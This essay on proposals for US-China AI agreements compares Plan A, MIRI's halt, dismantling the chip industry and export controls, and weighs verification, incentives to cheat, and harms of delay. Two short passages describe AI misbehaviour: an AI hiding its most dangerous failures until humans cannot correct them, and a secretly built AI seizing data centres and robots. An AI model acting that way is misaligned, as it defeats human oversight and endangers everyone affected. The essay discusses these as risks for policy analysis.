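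To illustrate how long that might take, suppose each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk from AI, while the other dangers add 0.2 percentage points of risk a year. Waiting another year is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to 2%, because a tenth of 2% is 0.2 points. Someone who puts the initial risk at 60% should therefore wait about 32 years, and someone who puts it at 5% should wait about nine. For people as worried as Plan A's designers, the main reason to stop waiting after ten years is the fear that the deal would not last longer.

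Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, because even a partial or poorly executed version would help. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who work on safety alongside AI systems to settle on wrong answers and continue when they should stop. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to choose a shutdown.

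### A halt, or an end to the chip industry

MIRI argues for a halt on the premise that nobody can make superintelligence safe with anything like current methods. If that is right, approaching it slowly has the same outcome as approaching it quickly. MIRI also thinks that leaders who shared even a fraction of its concern would accept very intrusive inspections, spend billions of dollars to improve them and threaten to destroy AI facilities they could not check. It calls this "verification at gunpoint". It sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle.

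One objection to a halt is that it has to control what people learn as well as what they build. *Plan A by AI 2040* criticises the AI Futures Project's description of a shutdown, in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold. The reviewer expects that slowing progress this much would require massive AI-assisted surveillance, because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be much fuzzier than it is for cloning. The AI would have to be good enough to enforce the ban but not so advanced that the ban came too late.

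MIRI's own evidence supports part of this objection. It cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Perfect control of chips would therefore have prevented only about a third of them, although developers often have to test a method at a much larger scale before they can rely on it. MIRI's draft also restricts research for this reason. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, methods would improve at about a third of the present rate.

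The same evidence counts against the version of Plan A that limits chips more tightly than research. Its supporters reply that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario proposes going further and dismantling the chip industry. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them, the machines that print the most advanced circuits and the equipment used to build those machines. They would also break up the teams that know how to do the work.

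The commenter expects that rebuilding all this would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave plenty of time to negotiate again if the agreement collapsed. China's experience somewhat supports that estimate. Another commenter says China has been trying to build the most advanced type of circuit-printing machine since about 2019, and cites a Reuters report that it completed a prototype in 2025 and aims to make working chips with it by 2028. If China meets that target, the effort will have taken about nine years, with help from former employees of the Dutch company ASML. Countries that had only recently closed their factories might rebuild faster, because many of the engineers would still be available.

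A member of the AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, apart from the advantage it would give a secret project. The commenter replied that a secretly built AI would have much less to take over. Under Plan A, it could try to seize huge data centres and an economy full of robots. Without them, it would first have to help build factories, which other states would notice and could bomb. This reply is persuasive for an AI that needs industry to do harm, but not for one that could design a biological weapon.

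Supporters of a long halt also need a use for the time. The commenter hopes that the world will grow more peaceful on its own, and points out how far relations between France and Germany have improved since 1926. Others would use the time to raise human intelligence through genetics. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this would take at least several decades to change a whole population, and that smarter people might build superintelligence sooner.

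### Keeping a national lead

A government that doubts any deal with Beijing can instead try to stay ahead of China in AI. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that the right policy depends on whether AI is heading for superintelligence. If it is, they would tighten export controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). This approach needs no inspectors and no trust in China. Even a modest lead could be decisive if a superintelligence would be hard for others to copy quickly.

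But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it for safety work. Kokotajlo expects that work to take more than a year, and probably much longer without help from trustworthy AI. If the United States were one year ahead and needed three, it would have to either launch a system it did not understand or let China catch up. A race that one country wins also concentrates power in whoever controls the winning system.

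Export controls can also make a later agreement more or less likely. In the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*, China accepts the deal partly because it is losing and an enforced tie would be an improvement. An American lead therefore gives Washington something to offer. But the controls deepen suspicion. Fudan University, in Shanghai, writes that the linked aims of keeping American technological dominance and preventing China from catching up shape the debate in Washington. It also notes that Anthropic called in May 2026 for measures to slow China's AI development. Chinese officials who share Fudan's view may see a proposal for joint limits as another way to keep China behind.

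Another version of this position is that governments should leave AI development to a few leading American companies and regulate them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario argued that governments can watch two frontier developers far more easily than a dozen on three continents, and that a pause would give the others time to catch up. The commenter also thought that researchers solve safety problems better when they can study the next model than when they have to guess what it will be like. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could hide the most dangerous failures until people could no longer correct them, so studying each new model might not reveal them in time.

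### If superintelligence is not near

Many people reject these agreements because they do not expect superintelligence soon. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that Plan A seemed so implausible that he did not know where to start. He described a gulf between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those, like him, who do not. thezvi disagrees with Lee's view but accepts that anyone who holds it should oppose Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* also concedes that its author is wrong about everything if AI brings only some impressive inventions in the 2040s.

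Brookings argued in February 2026 that strict controls make little economic sense unless superintelligence is close, because they shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and encourage Chinese firms to replace them. It supported this by saying that AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall". That claim is now out of date. Within months, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism. Rapid progress does not prove that superintelligence is near, but opponents of an agreement can no longer base their case on progress having stalled.

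Someone who is unsure whether superintelligence is near can calculate how likely it must be for the agreement to be worth having. In the first table, the agreement lowers the worried reader's risk by 14 points. Suppose it does two points of harm, and no good, if superintelligence is not near. If p is the probability that superintelligence is near, the agreement is worth having when 14p > 2(1 − p), which means p must exceed 12.5%. If the harm were ten points instead of two, p would have to exceed 42%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a doubter needs to estimate the harm from a needless agreement as carefully as the date of superintelligence.

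Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author worked on the plan, replies that governments would not adopt Plan A until the danger was much clearer, and that even in the scenario they do not adopt it before 2028 or 2029. Until then, they could take cheap and reversible steps. Waiting limits the harm from a mistake, but it gives a state that intends to cheat more years to hide chips.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would accept

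Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Some critics think that is too high because they expect at least one of the two governments to refuse.

Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. *MAD problem* reports that the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of any deal that might fix their country in second place. Plan A would let China catch up, which should help in Beijing but makes the plan harder to sell in Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April that if America does not win in AI, "then it's game over".

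A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario argued that the deal might make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of Xi Jinping and the people around him, who would decide whether to sign. Another commenter replied that these leaders would probably lose a race to the United States, and could then lose their power or their lives. That gives the leaders a reason to sign only if they believe superintelligence is coming, and the same commenter thought they still saw AI as just an important economic and military technology.

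The two governments may also want different things from their talks. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) cites an analysis by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks China worries mainly about falling further behind, while American officials talk about terrorists and criminals misusing AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) welcomes a narrower project, the planned protocol for keeping powerful models away from such groups. The protocol would not require either side to slow down or admit inspectors, so it would do little about the danger of a race between the two governments.

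Supporters of a larger deal argue that what is politically possible can change quickly. *Plan A by AI 2040* compares the present with the late 1940s, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The reviewer thinks that the plan came reasonably close to working and that relations are better now, but admits that the long wait for real nuclear agreements is a reason for concern. The Center for American Progress reports that leading AI companies have called for coordinated and verifiable pacing, but that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has formally paused. It warns that important groups may not take up the idea until Washington or Beijing shows interest. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen.

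### Signing in order to slow a rival

Plan A argues that a secret project would not be worth starting, because it would probably fail or get caught. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might have another motive. If the agreement slows the United States, China benefits from signing whether or not its secret project succeeds.

The objection gives China a good reason to sign but a weaker reason to cheat. China would benefit from the American slowdown even if it kept every rule. Cheating would put that benefit at risk, because the United States would probably start racing again once it discovered the violation.

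Let V be what the American slowdown is worth to China, W the value of a successful secret project and p its chance of success. Let q be the chance of getting caught and P the penalty. An honest China gains V. A cheating China gains (1 − q)V + pW − qP, so cheating pays only if

pW > q(V + P).

In an illustrative case, cheating gives China a 10% chance of winning a $10 trillion prize and a 65% chance of getting caught within ten years. If China placed no value on the slowdown, the penalty would have to exceed about $1.5 trillion to deter it. If the slowdown were worth $1 trillion to China, a penalty of about $540 billion would be enough, because getting caught would also mean losing the slowdown.

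The deterrent is weaker if discovery comes late. A state caught after eight years would already have had most of the benefit. If, on average, it had received half of the benefit by the time of discovery, the penalty in the example would have to be about $1 trillion. Deterrence also depends on how much a state would gain by winning the race. *Plan A by AI 2040* asks whether the losers would be ruined or would merely be billionaires in a world of trillionaires. In the second case, even a small chance of getting caught might be enough to deter cheating.

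The United States can also work out how much ground it would lose to a secret project. By the earlier estimate, a project with a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's chips would take 14 years to do what the laboratory does in one. At that rate, each year of the agreement would let a secret project gain about 26 days on a rival that had stopped work completely. Under Plan A, China would gain far more than that on the United States legally.

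Insurance is a more plausible reason to cheat. A government that expects the agreement to collapse might hide some chips and leave them switched off. Unused chips draw no power and need few staff, so they are hard to find. The government could tell itself that it was only being careful, but if inspectors found the chips, the other side would have little reason to believe that.

### Harm from the agreement itself

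Even a successful agreement would do some harm. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found the prospect of the American and Chinese governments monitoring all computing in real time at least as frightening as superintelligence.

Astral Codex Ten replies that chip regulation need not reach ordinary users. Under Plan A, the rules apply to factories, large buyers and data centres, much as governments already regulate addictive medicines. The makers of Xanax, an anxiety drug, have to register and admit inspectors, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and nobody thinks the rules have created a police state. Astral Codex Ten expects the chip industry, now about as regulated as the average American industry, to join the most heavily regulated 5%. The United States already has similar rules, having begun in January 2026 to require chipmakers to check the identity of certain customers and the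 security of those customers' sites.

The comparison suits Plan A's early years better than a halt. MIRI's draft would have inspectors interview researchers and track where they work, and its registration limit is low enough to cover a few servers in a university. As the author acknowledges, the history of drug laws is also less reassuring than the example of Xanax, because bans on cocaine led to street searches and police raids without warning. Which comparison fits may depend on how many people want to break the rules and how small an illegal project can be.

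Plan A would also give governments more power over AI. It would ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its designers hope to compensate by publishing research, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. They expect that in 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without publishing the research. The controls would also extend beyond computing. *Introducing Plan A* describes closely monitored economic zones for industry that relies on advanced AI, and the scenario caps the United States at 80 million robots in 2032.

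A race also concentrates power, possibly in one company or in the government that seizes it. Because this harm belongs on both sides of the formula, H should include only what the agreement adds to it.

Inspections carry a risk of espionage, and the fear of it can do damage even when no one is spying. According to *MAD problem*, some people in China worry that American requests to share safety data are a trick to get technical secrets. A government that believes this may withhold information about a real accident.

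The harm from delay is easy to underestimate. *Introducing Plan A* argues that its slow path would still bring cures for cancer by 2035 and yearly economic growth in double or even triple digits. If so, people would lose little by waiting until 2040 for superintelligence. A halt would postpone many of these benefits too. One of the commenters who debated dismantling the chip industry pointed out that a century's delay is more than twice as bad as a decade's. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit loses 26% of its present value if it arrives ten years late and 95% if it arrives a century late. Plan A could also hurt investors. The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry expects that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as dismantling would, because investors could not be sure that the initial pause would end.

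An agreement can also make governments too confident. Suppose, again for illustration, that they initially see a 30% chance that a secret project exists, and a 65% chance that inspectors would find it within ten years if it did. If the inspectors find nothing in that time, the chance that a project exists falls only to 13% (0.3 × 0.35 ÷ 0.805). A government that treats the lack of findings as proof that there is no project may cut the budget for inspections or stop preparing for the agreement to collapse.

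Under a complete halt, governments would also lose track of what a secret project could achieve, because no legal laboratory would be doing similar research. MIRI has considered letting international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with about as many chips as they think a cheat might have, to learn roughly how far a cheat could have got. This would mean building the kind of AI that the agreement forbids, and MIRI has not decided whether it would be wise.
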